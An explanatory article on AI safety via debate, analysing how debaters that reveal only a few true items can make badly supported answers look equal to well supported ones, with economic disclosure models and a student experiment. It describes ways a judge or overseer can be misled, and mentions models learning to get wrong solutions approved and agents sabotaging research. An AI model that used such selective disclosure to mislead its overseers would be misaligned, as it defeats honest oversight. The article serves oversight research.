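# Selective revelation of evidence in debate: how partial disclosure can make unequal claims look equally strong to a judge

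## Debate before a judge who sees only part of the evidence

In AI safety, debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable AI system, decides which made the better case. The judge cannot read everything the two systems have read, so each side shows a small part of it. Choosing that part because it favours one answer is selective disclosure. Even if every item shown is true, the judge may badly misjudge how much evidence supports each answer.

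### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems receive the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, having been told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. During training, a system plays against copies of itself and learns whatever makes the judge favour it.

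Whether this training produces honest systems depends on the proposal's central claim, that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of passports can still weigh that last point. The full case for either destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch. Irving and colleagues argue that one branch can stand in for the tree if both debaters are strong, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was best.

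People now steer AI systems largely by rating their output, but ratings lose their value once raters cannot tell good work from bad. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems beyond that point scalable oversight. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced debate as a proposal, describes a judge who can reason about a few arguments at a time but cannot sift through all the possible ones. The hope is that debaters will do the sifting. But debaters select arguments in order to win, so what they present may not be typical of what they leave out.

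Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed for one answer, so the judge sees only what that system chooses to show. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the consultant is assigned the true answer in some runs and the false one in others, and the judge can question it before choosing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) favours as the cleaner comparison "open" consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. Assigned consultants do badly partly because they sometimes have to defend falsehoods.

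### Where the proposal stands

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts debate "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight, but its researchers have also set out what remains to be shown. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) drafts a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It considers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims: training has brought the agent close to the best possible play, an agent playing this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases, that fraction stays small once the agent is at work, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

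The argument also depends on human judgments that reliably reward correct answers, and on assurance that the agent does not avoid high-reward strategies during training to prevent them from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case on this basis. They also raise a concern that applies directly to selective disclosure. If the debaters argue over a question such as whether a research paper contains untrue claims, the debate may let through a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading.

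Experiments since then have given the method some support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without an opponent, the stronger model learned to get wrong solutions approved. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the best accuracy on new problems rose by about two percentage points. Carro and colleagues found that people judging unfamiliar scientific and technological claims went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). AI judges mostly showed no comparable benefit. Neither team varied how much evidence supported each side, so the results don't show what happens when a weakly supported answer has enough good evidence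 to fill a debate.

### The evidence pool and the disclosure budget

The evidence pool is all the items that bear on a question, whether or not the judge sees them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the pool is a detective story. Two language models that have both read the whole story accuse different suspects, and the rules forbid them to bring in outside facts or invent new ones. Most pools of interest are far larger, such as the studies on a drug or the logs of an AI agent's work over a year.

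The disclosure budget is the greatest number of items a debater may show the judge. Reading time alone makes some limit necessary. Irving and colleagues considered questions about a ten-gigapixel image or the whole internet, where debaters could reveal only small parts. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) treat human time as one of the most valuable resources in oversight and measure the work a debate requires of the judge by the number of bits the judge has to inspect. In their experiments, Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words to keep people's attention, so a whole debate came to about 600 words.

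Checking evidence also takes effort. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the judge can trust what a debater reveals, so someone must be able to verify it. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) mathematically model limits on both disclosure and checking. Their judge has the "patience" for a fixed number of items, divided equally between two debaters, and can verify only one item in each debate.

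Kenton and colleagues found a further reason for a length limit when they tried training without one. The critic's replies kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost all problems because the judge favoured length. Caps of up to 150 words fixed this but sometimes prevented the critic from explaining itself properly. A faster judge could handle a higher limit, but a judge able to read and weigh the entire pool of evidence would have little need for debaters.

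*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) gives the usual reason for trusting debate, which is that the party in the right will generally have "more and better arguments". When a budget limits how much each side can present, having better arguments still helps, but having more arguments helps much less once both sides have enough to fill their allowance.

### How true items can mislead

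Suppose a hotel has 1,000 reviews from real guests, of which 100 are favourable and 900 are not. The owner may print ten of them in a brochure and chooses ten favourable ones. The printed reviews are all honest and unaltered, and a reader who could look them up would find them genuine. But ten reviews drawn at random would include one favourable review on average, and the chance of drawing ten favourable ones is about one in fifteen billion, so the brochure's favourable impression comes almost entirely from the owner's selection.

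Choosing which reviews to print is different from lying, which the owner would do by printing a review that no guest wrote or by cutting the word "not" out of a real one. Debate offers a defence against lies because an opponent can point to the false item and the judge can check it. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis because debaters do not benefit from lying if the judge can test and punish a lie that the opponent has pointed out. Checking does not help against the brochure, because each of its ten reviews would pass. Similarly, in the trial with images of handwritten digits that accompanied the 2018 proposal, debaters could not misreport a pixel, but they could choose which pixels to reveal in order to fool the judge.

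Concealment means showing fewer items than the budget allows in order to hold back unfavourable ones. An owner with only six favourable reviews might print those six and leave the other four spaces empty. A reader who knows there are ten spaces can then ask why four are blank. A debater can avoid raising that question by filling the gap with something harmless, such as a review that mentions only the weather. In Kovařík and Carey's model, where debaters must reveal something on every turn, a debater who has run out of helpful items turns to irrelevant ones.

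Some arguments are also too complicated for the judge to check. The owner might present a statistical model that adjusts the ratings for season and type of guest and produces a high average. The model could contain an error that the reader cannot find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules for the harder case in which even the opponent cannot find the error. The ten reviews are short and plain, but a reader who understands them fully still knows no more about the other 990.

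Selective disclosure can occur in good faith. The owner of a good hotel with 900 favourable reviews would also have to choose ten, and would very likely choose the warmest. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a debater restricted to correct claims still decides which of them to present, how to frame them and in what order. Kovařík and Carey list selective provision of evidence among the ways a debate can fail, along with stalling, manipulation and collusion.

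### Measuring what an item is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence, such as a hotel review, should change a reader's belief in a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the hotel is clean, and that 60% of a clean hotel's reviews praise the rooms as spotless, compared with 20% of a dirty hotel's. A randomly drawn review with that praise has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. If 5% of a clean hotel's reviews complain about stained sheets, compared with 20% of a dirty hotel's, a randomly drawn review with that complaint has a ratio of 5/20, or 1/4.

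Each ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who begins undecided has odds of 1 to 1. After two reviews with praise and one with a complaint, the odds are 3 × 3 × 1/4 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is how Kovařík and Carey set out their model:

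log-odds after an item = log-odds before it + log(likelihood ratio)

With natural logarithms, each favourable review adds 1.10 and the complaint subtracts 1.39, so the reader starts at 0 and ends at 0.81, the logarithm of 2.25. The size of each step is the item's evidence strength, and the sign shows which side it favours. The steps add up like this only if the items are independent given whether the claim is true. Ten reviews from one wedding party that slept in the same freshly cleaned wing are much weaker evidence than ten separate reviews.

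The calculation is also valid only if nobody selected the items. A naive judge treats the disclosed items as if this were true. Given a hotel brochure with ten reviews praising spotless rooms, such a judge would multiply ten ratios of 3 and get odds of 59,049 to 1 that the hotel is clean. But the ratio of 3 applies to a review drawn at random, and the owner searched through 1,000 reviews to find these ten. Kovařík and Carey deliberately make their judge naive in this way, as they state in a footnote.

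### Support share, balance of strength and coverage

The support share is the fraction of items in the pool that favour the claim. It is simple, but it counts a passing compliment and a report of bedbugs equally. Suppose a pool contains 100 independent reviews. Ninety mention a pleasant stay, which is only slightly more common in clean hotels, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The other ten report bedbugs, and each has a ratio of 1/4. The support share is 90%.

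The balance of evidence strength is the sum of the log-ratios in the pool, with favourable items counted as positive and unfavourable ones as negative. The pleasant stays contribute 8.6 and the bedbugs subtract 13.9, leaving a balance of −5.3. A reader who began undecided and read the whole pool should put the odds at nearly 200 to 1 against a clean hotel, although nine in ten reviews are favourable. If all items were equally strong, the support share would determine the direction of the balance, and the size of the pool would then determine its magnitude. Irving and colleagues recognised that arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence are awkward for debate, where refuting a single point is supposed to be enough to defeat an argument. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, and left it to experiments to show whether people can judge such debates.

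The share of the pool that the judge has seen is a separate matter from both. Ten reviews may be ten out of twelve or ten out of 1,000, and a brochure that prints them without stating the total looks the same in either case. Counting items can also overstate how much of the evidence the judge has seen. If the owner of the bedbug hotel prints ten of the pleasant stays, the reader sees a tenth of the reviews but only about 4% of the pool's total evidence strength, counting both sides. Even 99 items out of 100 may be too few if the missing one is a health inspector's order to close the building.

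## How equal disclosure hides unequal support

When both debaters have enough good items to fill their disclosure budgets, the judge sees two equally full cases, no matter how unequal the rest of the evidence is. Kovařík and Carey built a simple mathematical model of debate in which the size of the resulting error can be calculated exactly.

### The feature debate

The model, called a feature debate, describes the world as a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, much as an image is a list of pixels. Two debaters know the value of every feature. Each first answers a question, such as how likely a claim is to be true, with a number between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time. After each has revealed N features, the judge makes its own estimate. A debater's score is how far the opponent's answer is from the judge's estimate minus how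 far its own answer is, so one debater's gain is always the other's loss.

In the version with independent evidence, the question is whether a hidden fact is true, and the features are independent of one another given that fact. Kovařík and Carey think this is often a reasonable approximation when people weigh pros and cons, such as when choosing a car, and an especially good one for questionnaire results from unrelated respondents. Each feature then has a fixed evidence strength. The judge starts with its prior, the log-odds it held before the debate, and adds the strengths of the features shown, counting unfavourable ones as negative.

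Each item favours the claim, counts against it, or is irrelevant. The debater with the higher answer wants to raise the judge's estimate, so it shows favourable items, while its opponent shows unfavourable ones. No item changes the value of another, and neither debater can use up the other's items. Each therefore does best by showing its N strongest items, whatever the opponent does and whoever goes first.

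The judge starts from the correct prior and updates correctly on each item, but its naivety is an assumption, so the results below are not evidence of how real judges reason.

### The judge's error

Call the total strength of all favourable items in the pool F, and the strength of the favourable items shown f. Let U and u be the same quantities for the unfavourable items. A reader of the whole pool would reach log-odds of

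prior + F − U

while the judge reaches

prior + f − u.

Subtracting the judge's figure from the full one gives

(F − f) − (U − u).

Each bracket is an undisclosed remainder, meaning the total strength of the items on one side that the judge has not seen. The judge's error is therefore the favourable remainder minus the unfavourable one. This error is zero whenever the remainders are equal, however large they are. More skilful debaters can't reduce a difference between the remainders, because both sides are already showing their best items.

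### A pool of 1,000 items

Suppose 900 of the hotel's 1,000 reviews now support the claim that it is clean and 100 count against it. The owner again prints ten in a brochure, but this time a critic may print ten beside them. Each review has a strength of 0.1, so it multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.1. The reader starts undecided.

All the reviews together give log-odds of 90 − 10 = +80, or odds of more than 10³⁴ to 1 that the hotel is clean. In the brochure, the owner's ten reviews add 1 and the critic's ten subtract 1. The reader ends at 0, a probability of 50%. Other pools give the same result:

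| Reviews for / against | Log-odds from all reviews | Reader's log-odds | Undisclosed remainder for | Undisclosed remainder against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | +80 | 0 | 89 | 9 |
| 550 / 450 | +10 | 0 | 54 | 44 |
| 100 / 900 | −80 | 0 | 9 | 89 |

In each row, the difference between the remainders equals the reader's error. The brochure would look the same for any number of favourable reviews from 10 to 990, which makes 981 possible splits.

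Because of the scoring rule, the debaters learn to give the same wrong answer that the judge reaches. In the 900/100 pool the true answer is almost 100%. A debater who gives that answer against an opponent who answers 50% will lose half a point, because the judge ends at 50%. Kovařík and Carey prove that in a debate with independent evidence, the only equilibrium answer is the estimate the judge will reach when both sides play optimally. Two well-trained debaters would therefore both answer 50% for all three pools in the table.

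The problem also arises when the judge estimates a quantity. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of the observations in a pool equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only nines and the other shows the same number of fours, a reader who averages them gets 6.5.

### Why a sceptical judge does no better

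A sceptical judge would know that the owner and the critic chose their reviews to win. But with this brochure, the judge cannot use that knowledge to work out the split, however they reason.

A judging rule determines the verdict from the debate record and the judge's background knowledge, and may also use a coin toss. If the record and background knowledge are the same in two cases, the rule must give the same chance of each verdict in both. The 900/100 pool and the 100/900 pool produce the same record, ten equally strong reviews on each side, but the correct verdicts are opposite. Any rule is therefore as likely to accept the claim when it is badly supported as when it is well supported. If the two pools are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, no better than guessing.

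The same holds for a judge who reasons in probabilities. The brochure is equally probable under either pool, so the likelihood ratio of the whole record is 1. A judge who was 70% sure that the pool was 900/100 rather than 100/900 should still be 70% sure after reading it.

Scepticism makes the judge's confidence better calibrated. Suppose the judge wants to estimate the support share and starts by treating every share as equally likely. A naive judge takes the 20 reviews for a random sample, estimates a share of 50%, and is about 95% sure that the true share lies between 30% and 70%. In the 900/100 pool, the true share is far outside that range. A sceptical judge concludes only that each side has at least ten reviews, so the share is somewhere between 1% and 99%. This judge knows that the brochure doesn't settle the question, and can decline to decide or ask for more evidence.

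### When different pools leave different records

The argument applies only if different pools of evidence produce the same record. This requires that the weaker side can fill its budget, that its best items are as strong as the other side's, and that the debaters can only show items they choose.

A larger budget can exhaust the weaker side's evidence. If the owner and the critic may print 150 reviews each, the critic of the 900/100 hotel runs out after 100 and has to leave 50 spaces empty or fill them with irrelevant reviews. The owner's reviews add 15 and the critic's subtract 10, so a naive reader reaches +5, or odds of about 148 to 1 that the hotel is clean. A sceptical reader can work out the exact split if they know that there are 1,000 reviews, that each one favours one side or the other, and that the critic would have printed any further complaint.

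The larger budget makes no difference for the 550/450 hotel, because both sides still fill their 150 spaces and the log-odds stay at 0. The critic would run out of reviews only if the budget were above 450 each, and the reader would then have seen more than 900 of the 1,000 reviews.

Differences in strength also change the record, sometimes for the worse. Suppose ten of the critic's 100 reviews have a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The full evidence is still overwhelmingly favourable, at +78. But the critic prints those ten, which subtract 3, while the owner's ten add 1. The reader ends at −2, with odds of about 7 to 1 against a clean hotel. If the owner had the ten strong reviews instead, the reader would end at +2. With a budget this small, the verdict depends on which side has the stronger top ten. When strengths vary in the same way on both sides, a larger pile will often contain stronger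 top items, so a judge may be able to infer something about a pile's size from the strength of its top items.

Even when items of evidence are equally strong, a judging rule can take into account which ones each side presents. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) study a listener who has to find out which side has the majority of five equally informative, independent items but has time to hear only two. In one example, two people argue over which of two television channels is better, and an expert has written a report for each weekday naming the better channel that day. If each side presents one report, counting the reports gives a tie.

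Suppose instead that only one advocate speaks and presents two favourable reports. If any two are enough to win, the listener is wrong in the 10 of 32 possible patterns where exactly two reports favour the speaker. If the listener instead requires both reports to come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday, the number of mistakes falls to four. An advocate with three favourable days always has two in the same group, but an advocate with only two often doesn't. Glazer and Rubinstein show that when each side presents one report in turn, the best rule leads to three mistakes, the fewest possible in any debate limited to two arguments, each in the speaker's own favour. Under this rule, the listener accepts only certain days as answers to the day the first speaker named.

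People may already listen this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to an opponent who had cited Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. The two reports are equally informative, but a debater who skips Wednesday's seems to admit that it favours the other side.

A similar rule would work for the hotel if the split were lopsided. Before the owner chooses any reviews, someone randomly divides all 1,000 into 100 blocks of ten. The reader accepts the owner's claim only if the owner can print a block in which all ten reviews are favourable. With 900 favourable reviews, about 35 blocks would qualify on average. With 100, the chance that even one qualifies is less than one in a hundred million. The reader can therefore learn a great deal from ten reviews if the rule restricts which ten the owner may print. The rule works poorly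 for close splits. With 550 favourable reviews, a qualifying block exists only about a fifth of the time, so the reader would usually reject a claim that most of the reviews support.

Debaters could also make claims about items they don't show, but this helps only if an opponent can refute the claims. Otherwise, an owner with 100 favourable reviews could claim to have 900, just as an owner who really had 900 could. In the five-report example, Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which the first advocate lists three favourable days and loses if the opponent can produce a contrary report for any of them. The listener then makes no mistakes and has to check at most one report.

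Irving and colleagues describe a method that works for much larger counts, using prime numbers as their example. In the hotel case, an owner who claims 900 favourable reviews would have to state how many are in each half of the numbered list. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the critic picks a half whose count is false. The owner then divides that half in the same way. After about ten divisions, the two sides disagree about a single review, which the judge reads. The judge only has to add numbers and check one review, but the critic must know which half is wrong at every step.

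The feature debate model leaves out such claims. Kovařík and Carey consider this an important limitation and expect high-level claims, which debaters can later be held to, to be critical to debate's success. The 900/100 failure therefore applies to debates where each side can only show items, or where nobody can check its claims about the rest.

### Independence and the support share

Log-odds of +80 are suspiciously high. Even the closely divided 550/450 pool gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the hotel is clean. These figures assume that every review is independent, which is rarely true of hundreds of items. Guests may have stayed during the same festival, met the same cleaner or read earlier reviews before writing their own.

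The 900/100 pool is hard to reconcile with the model's assumptions. If favourable and unfavourable reviews both have a strength of 0.1, about 52.5% of a clean hotel's reviews must be favourable, compared with 47.5% of a dirty hotel's. A clean hotel would then have about 525 favourable reviews out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 900 would be practically impossible for either hotel, so anyone who found it should conclude that the reviews are not independent or that their strength is not 0.1.

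Dependence can also make the reader's error much smaller. Suppose the 900 favourable reviews repeat nine independent observations a hundred times each, and the 100 unfavourable ones all repeat a single observation. These ten observations give total log-odds of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or a probability of about 69%. A reader who stays at 50% has lost some information but isn't badly wrong about the hotel. The objection is therefore a good one against the figure of +80, and against any claim that selective disclosure always produces errors that large.

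It has less force when the question is about the support share itself, such as what fraction of the reviews are favourable. That fraction is 90%, 55% and 10% for the three pools, whatever caused the guests to write as they did. Kovařík and Carey's framework allows such questions, since it covers "To what degree is Y true?" as well as "Is Y true?". Overseers of AI systems may often need such answers, for example when they ask in what share of its tasks an agent followed its instructions.

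A naive judge who sees ten items on each side, and who again started with every share equally likely, will estimate 50% for all three pools. This estimate is wrong by 40 percentage points for the first and last pools and by 5 for the 550/450 pool. The argument from identical records still applies because it does not depend on independence. But a support share weights trivial and decisive items equally, so it suits questions about how often something happens better than questions about whether a single claim is true.

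### Where the favourable result holds

Kovařík and Carey conclude that debates with independent evidence are "approximately truth-promoting long before having had time to converge fully". This is right when the two remainders in their formula are small or nearly cancel each other, because the judge will then be close to the truth.

Small remainders are plausible when a few items account for most of the total strength. If each side's best item has a strength of 2 and each later item is half as strong as the one before, the remainder after ten items is only about 0.004. The remainders cancel in a pool of 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable reviews, where the reader's 50% is exactly right. The 900/100 pool meets neither condition because it consists of many weak items that mostly point one way.

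Kovařík and Carey also derive a limit on the error that a judge can calculate without seeing the rest of the pool. It applies if the debaters show their strongest items first and the judge knows that at most K items bear on the question. No unseen item can then be stronger than the last one its side showed. With s as the strength of the last item shown, taken from whichever side's was stronger, the judge's log-odds can be off by at most

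s × (K − 2N).

For the brochure with ten reviews a side, this is 0.1 × (1,000 − 20) = 98. The reader at 0 learns only that the full evidence lies between −98 and +98, which rules out almost nothing. In their model, debate is certain to give the right answer if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature without the other's help, but this pool would require 1,000 turns each.

Kovařík and Carey measure a debate's error in probabilities, so a large error in log-odds does not always mean a bad estimate. With 150 reviews a side, the reader of the 900/100 brochure reaches log-odds of +5 instead of +80, an error of 75, but the reader's probability is 99.3% when it should be almost 100%. The log-odds error for the 550/450 brochure is only 10, yet its reader remains at 50% when the full evidence, if independent, would justify more than 99.99%.

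## What a judge can infer when one side chooses the evidence

In a consultancy, the judge sees only the evidence that one side picked, like someone reading a hotel brochure with reviews chosen by the owner and none chosen by a critic. Economists have studied this situation since about 1980 as "verifiable disclosure". In their models, a sender has evidence that it can withhold but cannot fake, and a receiver who knows what the sender wants decides what to believe. In some versions the receiver can work out everything relevant that the sender knows, and in others almost nothing. How much the receiver can work out depends largely on how many items the sender has, how many it can show, and whether the receiver knows both numbers.

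### Unravelling

Suppose an inspector gives every hotel a score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and owners may print their score in their brochure or leave it out. If nobody printed a score, guests would expect the average, 3, from every hotel. Owners with a 4 or 5 would then gain by printing theirs. Once they did, a missing score would mean a 1, 2 or 3, and guests would expect a 2. Owners with a 3 would now print theirs, which would lower the expectation for the rest to 1.5, and owners with a 2 would follow. Only hotels with a 1 would have nothing to gain by printing their score, so guests would infer that any hotel without a printed score had a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

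Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. A salesman knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. He may report the facts, conceal them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misreport them. Milgrom showed that in equilibrium, when each party does the best it can given what the other does, the buyer learns everything that matters to the purchase.

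The salesman can always report everything, so he will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high. But a buyer who understands his strategy estimates products correctly on average. If none of his reports leads to a lower estimate than the full facts would, none can lead to a higher one either, and he gains nothing by being vague. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard should conclude that it does not exceed it by much.

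Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". The result no longer follows under a disclosure budget, because even a sender with a strong case has to leave out good items. Real receivers are also too trusting when a sender shows nothing. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments that found this, and field studies that found excessive concealment in food labelling and restaurant hygiene grades.

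### The best K of N

Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only K of the salesman's N facts. The facts are independent given the product's quality, and favourable ones are more likely when quality is high. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the K most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. If the salesman reports fewer than K, the buyer treats each missing report as the worst possible fact.

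This scepticism removes the benefit of concealment, because leaving a place empty hurts the salesman as much as showing the worst fact would. But the salesman can still benefit from choosing which facts to show. A buyer who sees K excellent facts knows only that the others are no better than excellent, and may learn very little about them from that.

The urns that Farina and colleagues used in their experiment show how much the buyer can still learn. Each urn contains balls marked A, B, C or D:

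| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. A sender draws N balls from it, returning each before drawing the next, and wants the receiver to believe the urn is red. The sender may show only one ball and always shows the best, where A is the best and D the worst. If N is 1, the chance of drawing an A is 45% from a red urn and 10% from a yellow one. An A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and a receiver who sees one should be 82% sure that the urn is red. If N is 10, the chance of drawing at least one A is 99.7% from a red urn and 65% from a yellow one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5 and the probability to 60%. If N is 50, nearly every sender has an A to show, and the receiver should stay at about 50%.

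A larger pool makes a B much more revealing. If N is 1, a B slightly favours red, by 25 to 20. If N is 10, a sender who shows a B must have drawn ten balls without finding an A, so the B favours yellow by about 127 to 1. As the pool grows, senders with a weak case can more often imitate those with a strong one, but the senders who fail to do so reveal more. Farina and colleagues call these the imitation effect and the revelation effect.

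Farina and colleagues measure the combined result by informativeness, which they define as the correlation between the true state (1 for red, 0 for yellow) and the receiver's guess, expressed as a probability of red. A receiver who learns nothing scores 0, and one who always learns the colour scores 1. With one ball shown, predicted informativeness is 0.48 at N = 1. Bayes' rule gives a peak of about 0.59 at N = 4. The imitation effect then dominates, and informativeness falls to 0.45 at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50.

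With three balls shown, the prediction is 0.70 at N = 3, 0.85 at N = 10 and 0.24 at N = 50. Ten draws separate the urns well because a red urn supplies three As about 90% of the time and a yellow one about 7%. With 50 draws, a yellow urn supplies three As 89% of the time.

Farina and colleagues prove that informativeness always rises with K, the number of items the sender can show, when N, the number the sender has, is fixed. A receiver who sees the best three items sees the best one and learns something more from the other two. They also prove that for any fixed K, informativeness falls to zero as N grows, provided that each item takes one of finitely many values and every value can occur in either state. This happens because every sender will eventually have K items of the best kind. For example, readers learn almost nothing from ten glowing reviews in a hotel brochure once even bad hotels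 can be expected to have that many.

### When evidence has no top grade

Selection may help the judge when items of evidence vary continuously, as measurements do. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies a decision-maker who sees the highest few of a larger number of observations. In the paper's main case, each observation is the true value plus random noise.

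Suppose each guest's rating equals the hotel's true quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the owner prints only the highest of ten ratings. That rating is too high on average, but a reader who knows the number of ratings and the distribution of the noise can subtract the average excess. The remaining error comes from how much the highest rating varies between sets of ten. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest rating is on average 1.54 above the true quality, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so the reader learns more from it than from one rating chosen at random. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, in which very high values are more common, the standard deviation of the highest rating is 1.24, and the reader learns less from it than from a random rating.

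Di Tillio and colleagues prove that adding observations to the pool the sender chooses from always helps the decision-maker when the noise is normal and always harms them when it is exponential, however many observations the sender shows. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. With Gumbel noise, a larger pool shifts the highest observation upwards by a known amount but leaves its spread unchanged, so selection makes no difference to the decision-maker.

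Even a single selected observation can reveal the truth as the pool grows without limit, if the noise distribution has an unbounded hazard rate. The hazard rate is the density of the noise at a given level divided by the probability that the noise exceeds that level. When it is unbounded, extreme values thin out faster and faster, so the highest ratings of a good hotel and a slightly worse one cluster tightly around different points, and a reader can tell them apart. Normal noise satisfies this condition, but exponential noise has a constant hazard rate, which leaves the reader uncertain however large the pool is.

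The urns give the opposite result because an A from the yellow urn looks exactly like an A from the red one. Arguments and documents are probably more like the urns. A judge may be able to sort them into strong, moderate and weak, but could hardly rate an excellent argument precisely enough to tell whether it was the best of 100 or the best of 1,000.

The judge would also have to know how the noise behaves at its extremes, where data are scarcest. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a family of distributions in which only the one with exactly exponential tails fails to reveal the truth in the limit, even though others are arbitrarily close to it.

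Where the condition does hold, a small disclosure budget can even help the judge. Di Tillio and colleagues consider a judge who pays for each observation examined and a sender who can gather observations cheaply. The judge does better by examining one observation chosen by the sender than by examining a random sample of any size, because a sender who wants to impress the judge gathers a large pool at its own expense.

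### An experiment with 414 students

Farina and colleagues tested the best-K-of-N model in 2023 with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each student played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new partner each time. The sender saw the urn's colour and the N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. Both players knew K and N. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers had a better chance of a prize for more accurate ones. K was 1 or 3, and N equalled K, 10 or 50, which made six versions of the game. Each student played only one version. The analysis covers the last 15 rounds.

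Farina and colleagues measured how informative the senders were separately from the receivers' mistakes. They calculated how well an ideal receiver who knew how the senders behaved would have done, and compared this with how well the actual receivers did. The predictions below differ slightly from the earlier ones because they use the balls the students actually drew.

| K | N | Predicted informativeness | Senders' informativeness | Informativeness with actual receivers |
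|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The senders' results move in the predicted directions, including the rise and fall with three balls. The fall from 0.73 to 0.39 is clear. The rise from 0.73 to 0.82 is significant at the 5% level, but Farina and colleagues caution that this depends on how they run the test. With one ball, the decline from 0.46 to 0.38 is only weakly significant and far smaller than the model predicts.

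Most senders largely followed the expected best-K strategy. About 56% did so in at least 80% of the rounds analysed, and 24% did so in all of them. But a minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, avoided misleading the receiver. They showed their best balls when the urn was red, but held these back and often showed their worst when it was yellow. These senders made up 9% of the total in the game where senders showed three of ten balls, and 17% in the game where they showed three of 50.

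These students are a large part of the reason senders were so informative at N = 50. In the game with three balls out of 50, their messages scored 0.90 for informativeness, compared with 0.48 for the largest group, which played close to the predicted strategy. They also earned less, 51 points a round compared with 65. Training that rewards an AI system for persuading a judge would tend to eliminate behavior that lowers its score, so for such a system the predicted 0.06 for one ball out of 50 may be a better guide than the 0.38 the students achieved.

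### How receivers adjusted for selection

Receivers understood that a good ball is weaker evidence when it comes from a larger pool, but they did not adjust enough. After seeing a single A, they guessed 0.82 on average when N was 1 and 0.64 when N was 50. If every sender showed the best ball available, the optimal guesses would be 0.82 and 0.50. But some senders in the experiment withheld their As when the urn was yellow, so an A at N = 50 justified a guess slightly above 0.50. The regression estimates from Farina and colleagues imply a best guess of about 0.55 against these senders, so the receivers were still about nine percentage points too optimistic.

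Receivers were also too optimistic when senders showed nothing. In the games where N equalled K, their guesses after an empty message were too high by about 10 points with one ball and 15 points with three. When senders in these games filled their budget, so that no selection was possible, guesses were on average 5 points too high with one ball and 3 points too low with three. When senders selected evidence from the larger pools, guesses were 5 to 12 points too high.

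Farina and colleagues can explain these errors by assuming that some receivers are fully sceptical and the rest are naive, taking selected balls at face value and inferring nothing from missing ones. Selection did more damage overall than concealment, because receivers faced selection in nearly every round when N was large, whereas senders with the smallest pools held back only about a third of the balls they could have shown.

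The last column of the table shows how much these mistakes hurt receivers. Going from three draws to ten made the senders' messages more informative, but receivers gained almost nothing. Their figure rose from 0.59 to 0.62, which is not a statistically significant difference.

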